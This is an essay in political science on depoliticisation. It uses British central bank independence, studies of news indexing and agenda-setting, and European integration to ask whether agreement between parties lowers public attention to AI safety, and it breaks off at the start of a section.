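# Depoliticisation of AI safety: party agreement, public attention and the effect of crises

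## Depoliticisation explained through British interest rates

Depoliticisation is any process that moves a question out of open political choice. A government can hand the question to an independent body, leave it to private actors, or talk about it as if there were no choice to make. British political scientists developed much of the theory from about 2000, with economic policy in mind. Their usual example is the government's decision in May 1997 to let the Bank of England set interest rates.

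The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because large shares of voters in Britain and the United States tell pollsters that AI worries them, yet parties have seldom fought an election over its safety. Perhaps the parties agree, so voters have nothing to choose between, and the issue disappears from campaigns and then from voters' minds. Or perhaps the issue is new and technical, and concerns about prices and hospital queues would crowd it out whatever the parties said. Everyday political discussion often confuses these explanations because people treat "nobody is arguing about it" and "nobody cares about it" as the same claim.

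### The terms

AI safety means preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including harm from misuse and from systems that escape human control. Disputes about data centres, office jobs or deepfakes of politicians concern AI but not AI safety, though some may well affect how people vote. A candidate who wins a seat by opposing a data centre does not show whether voters will reward a party for a policy on loss of control.

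Elite consensus exists when governments and the major parties publicly hold the same position on an issue. A cross-cutting division is a disagreement within the parties instead of between them. It can look like consensus from outside, since no party takes a side, but it is less stable because the parties will start fighting over the issue if one faction wins control of its party. Electoral contestation means that parties or candidates offer voters different positions on an issue and campaign on the difference. A difference that appears only in their manifestos doesn't count, because voters may never hear about it.

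Salience is how high people rank an issue among the issues they care about. Concern is how worried they say they are when asked about it directly. A person can be alarmed about antibiotic resistance but never think of it when voting, which is high concern with low salience. Issue entrepreneurs and focusing events can make an issue more salient. An issue entrepreneur is a party or politician who gains by raising an issue that the major parties have left alone. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely seen event that draws attention to a problem.

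### Three ways of asking what matters

Pollsters measure salience in three main ways, and the same public gives very different figures under each.

The open question asks people to name, in their own words, the most important issue facing the country. Gallup in the United States and Ipsos in Britain have asked versions of it for decades. An issue is counted only if respondents think of it without prompting. Coders then sort the answers into categories, and may put "robots taking our jobs" under unemployment. New issues without a settled name therefore score low.

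In the rating format, the pollster goes through a list and asks how important each issue is. Respondents don't have to choose between issues, so they can call all fifteen very important, and almost every issue scores high.

A forced-choice question also shows a list, but people must pick one issue, or sometimes up to three. This restores the trade-off between issues, though the list still reminds people of issues they would not have thought of. The result depends on what else is on the list, how many picks the pollster allows, and whether the item is worded as "AI", "technology" or "risks from advanced AI".

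In a hypothetical electorate, 60 per cent of people might call AI safety very important if asked to rate it. Only 6 per cent might put it in their top three if shown a list of issues, and 2 per cent might put it first. Just 0.5 per cent might name it unprompted in answer to an open question. All four figures would be correct for the same people on the same day, so a campaigner citing 60 per cent and a sceptic citing 0.5 per cent could both be quoting accurate figures.

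A claim that salience rose or fell is meaningful only if the question format stayed the same. The open question probably comes closest to measuring what is on voters' minds at an election, but it is imprecise when few people name an issue. With 1,000 respondents, a true share of 0.5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so even a doubling to 1 per cent between two polls would be hard to tell from noise. The open question can therefore miss real changes for an issue as small as AI safety has usually been. The rating format has the opposite fault, because it comes close to measuring concern rather than salience.

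Politicisation, the reverse of depoliticisation, has three parts. The issue becomes more visible, more actors get involved, and those actors divide into opposed positions. These can happen separately. A flood can dominate the news without dividing people into camps, and two schools of engineers can feud bitterly without the public noticing. Scholars of European politics call an issue politicised only when all three happen together. A week of headlines about a frightening AI incident would therefore make the issue more visible, but it may not draw in more actors or divide them.

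### What Parliament gave away

On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won a general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Until then the Chancellor had set them after hearing the Governor's advice. UK Parliament's *Bank of England Bill*, the transcript of the Commons debate of 11 November 1997, contains early versions of many of the arguments academics later made.

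Under the Bill, the Chancellor kept the power to set the inflation target, then 2.5 per cent. A new Monetary Policy Committee of Bank officials and outside appointees would choose the interest rate needed to meet it. The committee had to publish its minutes and its members' votes. If inflation was more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank had to write an open letter explaining why, what would be done about it and how long that would take.

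*Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2025) traces the economists' case for this kind of arrangement to the 1970s, when critics of postwar economic management argued that self-interested politicians timed economic stimulus to suit elections. The technical name for the problem is time inconsistency, which means that a promise may be sensible when a government makes it but no longer sensible when the time comes to keep it.

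A stripped-down version of the model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983 shows how the trap works. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that firms and unions expect when they agree wages, and *c* the value that a government puts on a burst of extra jobs. The government wants to make this quantity as small as possible:

½π² − *c*(π − πᵉ)

Inflation is harmful, but inflation above what people expected creates jobs. Once firms and unions have agreed wages, the government does best by choosing π = *c*. Firms and unions can work that out too, so they expect *c* from the start and inflation no longer surprises them. The country ends up with inflation of *c* and no extra jobs, a loss of ½*c*², whereas a believed promise of zero inflation would have produced no loss. A central banker who cares only about inflation has a *c* of zero and can keep that promise. On this account, ministers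 give up control of interest rates for the public good. Alistair Darling, the minister who opened the debate, told the Commons that long-term interest rates had fallen immediately after the May announcement and had stayed nearly a percentage point lower. This is the kind of evidence that would support the theory, but Darling was promoting the Bill, and other forces also move bond markets.

Peter Burnham, who gave the British literature its founding definition of depoliticisation in a 2001 article, had a less flattering explanation. As Wamsley summarises him, depoliticisation is a way of governing that places the political character of decisions at one remove, so that ministers escape the consequences of unpopular policies. A rise in interest rates hurts people with mortgages and firms with debts, but a Chancellor who no longer sets the rate can more easily avoid blame for it.

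Peter Lilley, the Conservative shadow Chancellor, had already made the charge in the November debate, saying that ministers wanted "to escape the blame for difficult decisions". He argued that interest rates affect jobs, savings and debts, and that setting them involves too much discretion to be left to experts as a technical matter. Someone had to take the blame, and he thought it should be the Chancellor.

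The credibility account and the blame account predict much the same statute, so we cannot use the statute to choose between them. One minister can easily hold both motives. In *The domestic origins of depoliticisation in the area of British economic policy*, Buller and Flinders (2005) thought that Burnham had described the change better than he had explained it. He had stressed the international financial system, and they added causes from within British politics.

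The blame account is stronger on how much control ministers kept. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, argues that governments which put contested decisions at one remove may "paradoxically enhance political control". The Conservative spokesman David Heathcoat-Amory made a similar criticism of the Bill in January 1998, in the third-reading debate published by UK Parliament. He said the Bank would work on a short-term contract from the Treasury, which would decide everything except short-term interest rates and would appoint committee members for less than a full parliamentary term. He exaggerated about the appointments, since the Governor was to choose some members. But the Chancellor did keep the power to set the target, even though ministers had given up the monthly rate decision and the headlines that came with it.

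### Tactics, levels and forms

Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, complained that the literature had no clear definition and offered a framework that separates three tactics a government can use to depoliticise a decision. With the institutional tactic, it hands the decision to a body at arm's length from ministers. With the rule-based tactic, it binds the decision to a published rule. With the preference-shaping tactic, politicians persuade the public that only one course is available.

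The Bank of England Bill used all three at once. The Monetary Policy Committee was the institution, and the 2.5 per cent target with its open letter was the rule. Darling supplied the persuasion in his speech, arguing that price stability was the only way to lasting growth and that markets would demand openness of any modern economy. Kenneth Clarke, the previous Chancellor, objected that an economic shock can bring the inflation target into conflict with jobs, at least for a while, and that the Bill told the Bank always to put the target first. Darling conceded that a tension sometimes exists in the short term. That concession matters because trading off inflation against jobs means choosing who gets hurt, whoever makes the decision. Flinders and Buller therefore speak of "arena shifting", meaning that the politics moves to a different setting.

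In a 2007 book, Colin Hay described a scale along which issues move. The lowest level is the realm of necessity, where people treat an outcome as fate. The private sphere of households and markets is above it, followed by the public sphere of open discussion outside government and, at the top, the governmental sphere, where ministers and legislatures decide. Politicisation moves an issue up the scale and depoliticisation moves it down. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, a chapter critical of Hay, lists some of his examples. The smacking of children moved up when governments took on the issue, state companies moved down when Britain privatised them in the 1980s, and environmental damage moves down when politicians ask shoppers to fix it by buying differently. The chapter argues that the scale describes these movements well but does not explain them, because it leaves out the ideology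 and interests that push an issue up or down. That criticism seems right, though the scale is still useful for describing how issues move.

Matthew Flinders and Matt Wood turned Hay's scale into three forms of depoliticisation, one for each step down. Wood, in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, describes them in plain terms:

- Governmental depoliticisation is delegation by ministers to experts or public agencies.
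- Societal depoliticisation happens when the media, interest groups, politicians and other prominent people stop discussing an issue as much as they did, so that it fades from public debate.
- Discursive depoliticisation presents an issue as a matter of fate, or allows discussion of only one option.

Interest rates after 1997 fit the governmental form of depoliticisation but fit the societal form badly. Newspapers reported each decision, committee members answered questions from MPs, and people with mortgages still noticed. Wood illustrates the general point with IVF treatment and prostitution, which governments may handle at arm's length while the public argues loudly about them.

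The same scheme can be applied to claims about AI. A government that sets up an expert body to test AI systems is delegating. If it leaves the standards to the companies that build the systems, it leaves the issue in the private sphere. If its ministers describe AI development as a race that no country can leave, they are presenting it as a necessity. But an issue can also be low on Hay's scale without anyone having moved it there. Companies were already deciding how to train and release powerful AI systems before most parties had any view on the matter. "Depoliticisation" describes a change, so the term does not fit an issue that was never political.

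### Whether the concept covers too much

The term covers so many forms that it is hard to name anything that is not depoliticisation. Burnham objects in a 2015 chapter that such broad uses lack analytical force and end in the bland assertion that "depoliticisation is everywhere". He would limit the concept to the methods that people who run a state use to try to avoid or manage economic crises.

Wood worries that an issue can be called depoliticised whether people discuss it constantly or not at all. In his examples, immigration is depoliticised in the discursive sense if politicians debate only how far to restrict it, even if it is the most discussed topic in the country. An issue that nobody mentions is depoliticised in the societal sense.

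Wood reasonably replies that the narrow version looks only at ministers and so overlooks the media, campaign groups and ordinary conversation, which help to decide whether an attempt at depoliticisation works. In a 2017 University of Sheffield blog post, Wood gave the example of that year's Grenfell Tower fire. Commentators complained that some people were depoliticising the disaster by blaming human error. Meanwhile, the government could set the terms of the public inquiry, and largely kept the funding of social housing outside them. An account that looked only for delegated powers would include the inquiry but overlook the public argument about human error. Hay (2014), in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, welcomed the newer studies but argued that the older theory already had the tools they needed, so they extend it rather than correct it.

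Burnham's warning and Wood's factual claims are both right, and a writer can act on both. The forms are harmless if the writer says each time which one they mean and what its absence would look like. The same Sheffield post contains a usable test, under which delegation counts as depoliticisation in action if public opposition to the policies declines along with it, and is otherwise only an attempt.

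If the societal form of depoliticisation means that people talk about an issue less, then "depoliticisation lowers public attention" is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. Testing whether agreement between parties lowers attention therefore requires measuring the agreement and the attention separately.

### Delegation came before consensus

The Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand used "depoliticisation" in an older sense, to mean consensus on goals. He wrote in 1962, in a passage that *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* quotes, that politics was turning into "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". Burnham's account centres on delegation instead. The history of the Bank of England Bill shows that consensus and delegation can come years apart.

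The Commons gave the Bill its second reading on 11 November 1997 by 364 votes to 139, and its third on 22 January 1998 by 207 to 116. The Conservatives, the main opposition party, cast nearly all the votes against it, joined by a few Ulster Unionists. Voters had not had a clear choice on the change at the election. Labour's manifesto had promised to reform the Bank and free its decisions from political manipulation, but Lilley reminded the House that Brown had said in February 1997 that the Bank must first build up a track record. The Liberal Democrats reasonably claimed to be the only major party that had campaigned for the change.

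Everyone in the debate agreed on the goal of low inflation, and Lilley said the Conservatives had been enemies of inflation for longer than Labour. The parties disagreed over who should set interest rates, but each also had its own dissenters. The Conservative Chancellor Nigel Lawson had drawn up a plan for an independent Bank in 1988, and by 1997 Norman Lamont, another former Chancellor, wanted the party to accept the principle. On the Labour side, Diane Abbott asked how anyone could modernise the economy by going back to the arrangements of the 1930s, and Llew Smith asked what ministers could do if stable prices led to job losses.

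That probably helps to explain why the Conservatives opposed the Bill so carefully. They voted against it but left open the option of keeping it. When Darling repeatedly asked Lilley whether a Conservative government would repeal it, Lilley would give no "knee-jerk" commitment and said the party would decide before the next election.

Edward Davey, then a new Liberal Democrat MP and later the party's leader, told the House in January 1998 that the Bank could be effective in the long term only with cross-party consensus on its independence. He warned that capital might leave the country if the Conservatives looked likely to win the next election with their policy unchanged. In his view, delegation by law still needed agreement between the parties to last.

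The Conservatives accepted the Bank's independence in February 2000, when Michael Portillo, within days of becoming shadow Chancellor, told the Commons that a Conservative government would respect it. The party did not campaign for repeal in 2001. The government had announced independence in 1997 and legislated for it in 1998, so a study that treated the founding of an independent body as a sign of party agreement would have dated the agreement nearly three years too early.

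Parties can agree on who should set interest rates without delegating the decision. Before 1997, both Labour and Conservative governments kept the decision with the Chancellor, but the parties still fought over what the rates should be.

### Two crises and no reversal

The financial crisis of 2008 severely tested the 1998 Act, and only one of the Act's two changes survived. The Act had given the Bank control of interest rates and moved the supervision of commercial banks from the Bank to a new Financial Services Authority. After the banks failed, the Conservatives promised to undo the second change, and the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition did so. Legislation of 2012 abolished the Authority and returned supervision to the Bank in 2013, while leaving the Bank in control of interest rates.

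The crisis therefore overturned half of the settlement, but only by moving a task from one unelected body to another. The coalition also created the Office for Budget Responsibility, an independent body whose forecasts, as Wamsley describes, now set the terms for tax and spending decisions. In 2015 Burnham judged that the British state had deepened its commitment to depoliticisation after the crisis. This case counts against the expectation that a shock will bring decisions back into open politics.

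Years of near-zero interest rates and large bond purchases by the Bank drew criticism from both main parties. John McDonnell, Labour's shadow Chancellor, announced a review of the committee's mandate in 2015 while promising to keep its independence. Theresa May, as Prime Minister, complained in 2016 that the policy had enriched people with assets while others suffered, but she did not change the arrangement.

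The inflation of 2022 looked more dangerous for the Bank, because this time it had missed its main target. Consumer price inflation reached 11.1 per cent that October, against a target of 2 per cent. Liz Truss, campaigning that summer for the Conservative leadership, said she would review the Bank's mandate, and one of her supporters, the Attorney General Suella Braverman, questioned its independence over interest rates. The Truss government then affirmed that independence, as did its successor. Labour defended the Bank throughout. Reform UK, a smaller party to the right of the Conservatives, went into the 2024 election with a plan to stop the Bank paying interest on part of the money that commercial banks keep with it. That is roughly what an issue entrepreneur would do, but Reform was attacking one of the Bank's practices, not campaigning to put the Chancellor back in charge of rates.

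Inflation and the cost of living were at or near the top of British issue polls in 2022. People cared a great deal about prices and mortgages, but hardly anyone made demands about who should set interest rates. Wamsley sees a wide populist revolt against government by experts across the rich democracies, on the left and on the nationalist right. That description fits many institutions, but the revolt against the Bank of England has mostly been limited to complaints.

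Party agreement is one explanation, since neither major party offered voters a different arrangement. Davey gave another in 1998, that investors would punish a party that threatened the Bank even before it took office. The autumn of 2022 showed how fast investors can react, when government bond prices collapsed within days of the Truss government's tax cuts. The two explanations are hard to separate, because fear of investors may hold the agreement together. The difference matters for other issues, because few agreements between parties are backed by the threat of a bond sell-off. An agreement on AI safety would have to survive a crisis without that threat.

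## How agreement between parties could lower public attention

British voters cared a great deal about prices in 2022, even though both main parties left interest rates to the Bank of England. So agreement between parties does not silence every subject close to it, and anyone who thinks it lowers public attention has to explain how. Political scientists have supplied the parts of an explanation, mostly while studying other things. Put together, the parts make a claim with four steps:

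1. Parties that hold the same position on an issue gain nothing by campaigning on it.
2. News media cover disputes among officials more than they cover agreement.
3. Voters take their sense of what matters from parties, directly or through the news.
4. Salience therefore stays low, even where concern is high.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, which makes the whole claim look firmer than it is. If each of the first three steps held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about half of cases (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

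### What a party gains from a dispute

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight that draws a crowd. The crowd outnumbers the two fighters, so the result depends on who joins in. The losing fighter has a reason to call for help, while the winning one would rather keep the fight private. Schattschneider's *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) had already treated scope, the number of people a conflict draws in, as one of the main ways conflicts differ. A later handbook chapter, *E. E. Schattschneider*, credits him with the idea of a "conflict of conflicts", in which issues compete for space on a crowded agenda.

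When the major parties agree on an issue, neither is losing, so neither has a reason to get the public involved. People outside the parties may be losing, but they reach fewer voters than the parties do.

Suppose a campaign persuades 3 per cent of voters to decide on an issue they used to ignore, and that these voters had previously split evenly between two parties. If 55 per cent of them trust party A on the issue and 45 per cent trust party B, A's margin over B grows by 0.03 × (55 − 45) = 0.3 percentage points, or 90,000 votes in an election where 30 million people vote. B loses whatever A gains, so B has a reason to draw attention to other issues. If these voters trust the two parties equally, A gains nothing, however many of them the campaign persuades.

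The arithmetic depends on how much voters trust each party, but step 1 covers only the parties' positions. Parties can promise the same thing while voters trust one of them more to deliver it. Both main British parties support a tax-funded health service, yet Labour has campaigned on the NHS for decades because voters have usually trusted it more on health. Political scientists call such questions valence issues, after a 1963 article by Donald Stokes. Step 1 therefore needs to require that voters trust the parties equally on the issue, as well as that the parties agree on policy.

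Parties can also avoid an issue deliberately, because a party that is weak on it does better to talk about something else than to argue. Green‐Pedersen (2007), in *The Growing Importance of Issue Competition*, used a database of party manifestos to show that Western European parties increasingly compete over which issues are on the agenda. Manifestos are an imperfect guide, since few voters read them, but the space a party gives an issue is at least a sign of what it wants to discuss.

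Two large parties that agree can keep an issue quiet only while no smaller party gives either of them a reason to take it up. *Going green*, a study of how other parties react when green parties raise the environment, argues that the reaction depends on how many votes a party stands to lose to the greens, and on whether political and economic conditions make the issue a potential vote-winner. In an interview about a later book, published by ECPR, the European association of political scientists, Green-Pedersen argued that small parties matter to large ones more as possible partners in government than as rivals for votes.

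*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, argues that new issues come to divide the parties because politicians who keep losing on the existing issues look for one that will split the majority. Most attempts fail, but race did divide the parties in the United States. In 1962 a national survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, and more than half of respondents saw no difference. In June 1964 the Senate passed the Civil Rights Act with the votes of 27 of its 33 Republicans and 46 of its 67 Democrats. But Barry Goldwater, one of the six Republicans who voted against it, became his party's presidential candidate that summer. By late 1964 about 60 per cent of respondents named the Democrats and 7 per cent the Republicans.

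That history fits step 1 but counts against a simple version of the whole claim. In some Gallup polls of 1963, about half of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, when most could hardly tell the parties apart on it. Demonstrations, and the violence against them, had raised the issue without a contest between the parties. But northern and southern Democrats were fighting each other in Congress, so this was a cross-cutting division, not a consensus. A split inside a party can evidently keep an issue in the news, so a study that counted both situations as "agreement" would produce the wrong answer.

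### What the news does when officials agree

Most discussions of step 2 start from the indexing hypothesis, which Bennett put forward in 1990 in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*. It holds that journalists at leading news organisations match the range of views in their coverage to the range officials express in mainstream government debate. Nobody has to order an editor to drop a subject, because it stops looking like news once no one powerful disputes it.

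Bennett's example is El Salvador, which American networks covered while Congress argued about human rights abuses there. After José Napoleón Duarte won the 1984 presidential election and Congress agreed to back him, NBC and most of the other mass media virtually dropped the story. When Bennett raised this with the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent. This is close to what step 2 predicts, but editors may also have dropped the story because the election had given it an ending.

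He tested this systematically on coverage of Nicaragua, where the Reagan administration wanted to fund the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. Two coders read the index entries for 2,148 *New York Times* news articles and opinion pieces from January 1983 to mid-October 1986, and recorded who expressed a view on the policy and whether they supported it. Officials expressed 604 of the 889 opinions in the news articles, while Americans outside government expressed only 139.

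Bennett then divided the time into 17 periods around votes in Congress. When congressional opposition made up a larger share of the opinions in the paper, the opinion pages were also more hostile to the policy, with a correlation of 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on another. In the spring of 1986 the White House accused opponents of being soft on communism, and the House gave way. Congressional opposition had averaged 19 per cent of the opinions in the *Times* just before, and it fell to 5 per cent. Opposition on the opinion pages also fell, although Harris polls had found that, on average, nearly 60 per cent of the public opposed the policy.

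These results show that the range of views narrowed, but step 2 needs the paper to have printed less about Nicaragua. Bennett did not test that. He does list the number of stories in each period, however, and dividing by the number of days gives a rough answer:

| Period | Items per day on Nicaragua |
|---|---|
| January 1983 to mid-April 1986, Congress divided | 1.6 |
| Mid-April to mid-August 1986, opposition collapsing but votes still to come | 1.5 |
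| Mid-August to mid-October 1986, funding approved | 0.7 |

Coverage hardly changed when the opposition collapsed, but it halved once Congress had decided. It seems to have depended more on whether a decision was pending than on how much disagreement there was. The pattern is only suggestive, because the counts include reports from the war itself and the last period is only two months long. It suggests a different version of step 2, in which agreement reduces coverage by ending the votes and deadlines that reporters write about.

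Zaller and Chiu (1999), in *Government's Little Helper*, pointed out that Bennett had measured congressional opinion from the same newspaper whose coverage he was trying to explain. They instead used roll-call votes and speeches in Congress, which they compared with 25 paragraphs of *Time* and *Newsweek* coverage for each of 35 foreign policy crises between 1945 and 1991. The correlation between the hawkishness of Congress and that of the magazines was again 0.63. They conceded that members of Congress may follow the press, which the correlation alone cannot rule out. When they added seven crises from the 1990s, they found the media more independent of Congress and the president than before. Like Bennett, they measured the slant of the coverage, not the amount.

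Bennett also expected indexing to explain election coverage less well, because journalists follow different conventions when covering campaigns. For example, they report opinion polls prominently during a campaign but often leave them out of stories about policy debates. The hypothesis therefore supports claims about attention between elections better than claims about issues dropping out of campaigns.

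### Where voters get their priorities

The best-known account of how politicians' messages reach the public is John Zaller's *The mainstream and polarization effects* (1992). In this account, when political leaders agree on a message, the people who follow politics most closely hear it most often and move towards it. When leaders disagree, attentive people hear both sides' messages but mostly accept their own side's, so attentive Democrats and attentive Republicans move apart.

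His example of agreement is President Nixon's surprise announcement of wage and price controls in August 1971, which commentators across the political spectrum welcomed. In a survey of political activists already under way, support for controls among Republicans jumped from 37 to 82 per cent almost overnight, while support among Democrats, who mostly favoured controls already, barely changed. Gallup found that public support rose by about 10 points over the following weeks.

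That is strong evidence that a united leadership can change which side people take. But none of these surveys measured how much prices mattered to people compared with other problems, so they don't show whether people then care less about the issue.

James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested the effect of party division in experiments published in 2013. They gave American participants short texts on either oil and gas drilling or the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They varied the strength of the arguments for and against the policy, and the information about the parties' positions. One version left out those positions, another described parties that disagreed mildly and each had members on both sides, and a third described parties that were far apart and internally united.

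When the parties disagreed mildly, participants generally moved towards the side with the stronger argument, even if their own party leaned the other way. When the parties were sharply divided, participants followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in the opinions they formed. If this carries over to real politics, keeping an issue out of party conflict may help people judge it on its merits, while bringing it in may make them hold their views more firmly.

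Neither version with party positions described a consensus, however, and the milder one was closer to a cross-cutting division. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, tested the two separately in a survey experiment on support for an energy law. Partisan motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to fit a commitment to one's party, weakened when people read that some members of both parties supported the law, but not when they read that the parties had reached a consensus. The result is another reason to distinguish consensus from internal division, in their effects on voters as well as on news coverage.

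These experiments all measured people's opinions of a policy, but step 3 is about priorities. Research on television provides better evidence. In an experiment published by Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder in 1982, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched the evening news over a week without knowing that the researchers had edited it. Among those who saw added stories about weaknesses in American defences, defence rose from sixth to second in a ranking of eight national problems. The stories came from news editors rather than parties, so the experiment is evidence only that news coverage affects voters' priorities, not that parties affect them directly. If parties influence priorities mainly through the news, step 3 depends on step 2, and the evidence that agreement reduces coverage is limited.

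In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) qualifies his earlier account. He argues that politicians often choose positions by guessing what voters are likely to want, so they are sometimes following voters when they appear to lead them. He also discusses Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their party's position in surveys but give it little weight when they vote. If so, they may also repeat their party's priorities without acting on them.

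Step 4 also needs some care, because low salience in a poll doesn't prove that voters would ignore an issue if something went wrong. Zaller gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time didn't show so deep a commitment. Kennedy may well have been right. The political scientist V. O. Key called this kind of potential reaction latent opinion. It gives parties a motive for agreement that the four steps leave out, because two parties that fear a reaction may both prefer not to provoke it.

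### Issues that never reach the parties

Parties can agree on an issue only if they have taken positions on it, and there are many issues on which they never do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's "Two Faces of Power" (1962) criticised political scientists who measured power by watching who won open disputes. It argued that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to questions that cannot hurt them. In its hypothetical example, a professor resolves to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing there, so the minutes would record no dispute. He may fear that colleagues will call him disloyal, or expect nobody to support him.

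It is difficult to study something that did not happen. Matthew Crenson did so in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that both had badly polluted air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. Several companies shared East Chicago's industry, while U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy. A strong party organisation also ran Gary's politics.

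Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had campaigned against pollution controls. He concluded that it had not needed to, because people in Gary anticipated its opposition and didn't push for controls. When the issue finally came up, the company avoided taking a clear position. Crenson then looked at 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where local leaders considered industry powerful.

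Two cities differ in many ways, and critics objected that people in Gary may have preferred secure jobs to clean air. The wider comparison makes that explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, since people in a city that depends on its factories have reason both to see industry as powerful and to value the jobs. Crenson's study is still useful for the question of party agreement because it raises the possibility that a dominant company could keep both politicians and the public quiet. In that case, the politicians' silence would not explain the public's.

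Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines how low public attention affects policy, through a study of the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters think about who may buy a company, so politicians gain little by mastering the subject and tend to rely on what managers tell them. When attention was low, managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. They had less influence on subjects that made voters angry, such as executive pay.

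In Culpepper's account, voters ignore the issue first and the parties then defer to business. The companies that build advanced AI systems have at least one of the advantages he describes, because they hold much of the technical knowledge legislators would need. Low public attention could therefore help produce party agreement on AI safety, as well as result from it.

### Other explanations for silence

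Culpepper's cases suggest the most serious alternative to the four-step claim, which is that parties agree because voters do not care. A party that expects an issue to win it no votes has little reason to develop a distinctive policy, so it adopts whatever officials or the other party propose. Agreement and low salience then appear together, as the four steps predict, but breaking the agreement would change little. The order of events can help distinguish the two explanations. If salience was already low when the parties agreed, their agreement cannot have lowered it, though it may have helped keep it low.

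Another explanation for low salience is that the issue is new or remote from daily life. Carmines and Stimson distinguished "easy" from "hard" issues in a 1980 article. An easy issue is long-standing, more symbolic than technical, and about what a government should achieve, so people can respond to it instinctively. A hard issue is technical and about how to achieve it, so voters find it harder to judge. The danger of losing control of an AI system is new and technical, and most people encounter it only in the news. If this explanation is right, salience should grow slowly as the issue becomes familiar, whether or not the parties agree.

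Other issues may also crowd out AI safety. When a poll lets each person name only one problem, part of that effect is arithmetic. Suppose that 4 per cent of people name AI safety and 20 per cent name prices. If inflation raises the share naming prices to 60 per cent, and every other issue loses in proportion, the share naming AI safety halves to 2 per cent without anyone changing their mind about AI. A fall that follows party agreement is therefore persuasive evidence that agreement lowered attention only if comparable issues did not fall as well.

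The early months of Covid-19 are the clearest evidence that agreement between parties does not always lower public attention. In late March 2020 the House of Commons passed emergency legislation without a formal vote, and the United States Senate approved about two trillion dollars of relief by 96 votes to 0. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Eric Merkley and colleagues found no Canadian members of parliament, from any party, playing down the pandemic on social media. Yet public attention was very high. In April 45 per cent of Americans named the virus to Gallup as the country's most important problem, and in Britain more than four in five people named it to Ipsos as one of the big issues.

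Americans' views of COVID-19 soon divided along party lines, but public attention was very high before the parties' positions hardened. People knew the pandemic mattered without politicians telling them, because their children's schools had closed and their relatives were ill. Reporters had new deaths and new rules to cover every day, whether or not officials disagreed.

The claim therefore has to be narrowed. Agreement between parties may lower attention to issues that people know about mainly from politicians and the news, but not to harm that they experience themselves. If an AI incident shut down hospitals or emptied bank accounts, the claim would not apply to AI safety, at least while the disruption lasted. Researchers also have to decide which kind of issue they are studying before they look at the polls. Otherwise, they could dismiss any poll that contradicted the claim by saying that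 people had experienced the harm themselves.

### Three predictions

In this narrower form the claim makes three predictions, and evidence from real cases could contradict each of them.

1. When the major parties move from disagreement to agreement on an issue that already has public attention, its salience falls over the next few years, while concern stays roughly level. This fails if salience holds up after the parties agree, or if most of the fall came before they did. An issue that never had much attention cannot test this prediction, because it has nowhere to fall.
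2. When a party that can win seats breaks the agreement and campaigns on the difference, news coverage rises and salience follows, even if the underlying problem has not changed. This fails if voters go on ignoring the issue, or if salience rose first and the party merely took advantage of it.
3. After a focusing event, attention fades faster where the parties agree on the response than where they divide over it. This fails if attention fades at the same speed in both situations, or if it lasts longer where the parties agree.

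## European integration and the end of party agreement

European integration, the process by which countries have handed powers to what is now the European Union (EU), is the best-studied case of mainstream parties agreeing on a major issue. For decades the main centre-left and centre-right parties in most member states supported it, and it decided few national elections. Then voters began to reject European treaties in referendums, parties hostile to the EU won seats, and Britain left. Most people learn about European treaties from politicians and the news, so the claim that party agreement lowers public attention should apply here.

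### The permissive consensus

V. O. Key coined the term "permissive consensus" in 1961, and Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold applied it to European integration in *Europe's Would-Be Polity* (1970). They argued that most people approved of integration in general but took little interest in the details, which left governments and officials free to strike deals. Their evidence came from opinion polls, and polls from the period do show wide approval. In one early American government survey, 82 per cent of West Germans, 78 per cent of Britons, and 63 per cent of people in France and Italy liked the idea of a unified Europe.

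But those polls measured whether voters approved of integration, and researchers did little to find out how much it mattered to them. Ernst Haas, whose 1958 book did much to found the academic study of integration, thought it "as impracticable as it is unnecessary" to consult general public opinion. Historians have since traced opposition back to the first years after the war, and some argue that later referendums mainly made it visible. The term fits Britain especially badly, because Labour split over membership before the 1975 referendum and campaigned in 1983 to leave.

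The term describes the public, whereas the four-step claim is about parties. Krouwel lists several studies which found that the major party families held similar positions on Europe and hardly competed over it. *European integration constrains party competition in the member states* reports that parties moved closer together in the policy areas where the EU had become more involved, and that the larger pro-EU parties moved most. Some of the agreement may therefore have followed from delegation to the EU, as it did with British interest rates.

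### The sleeping giant

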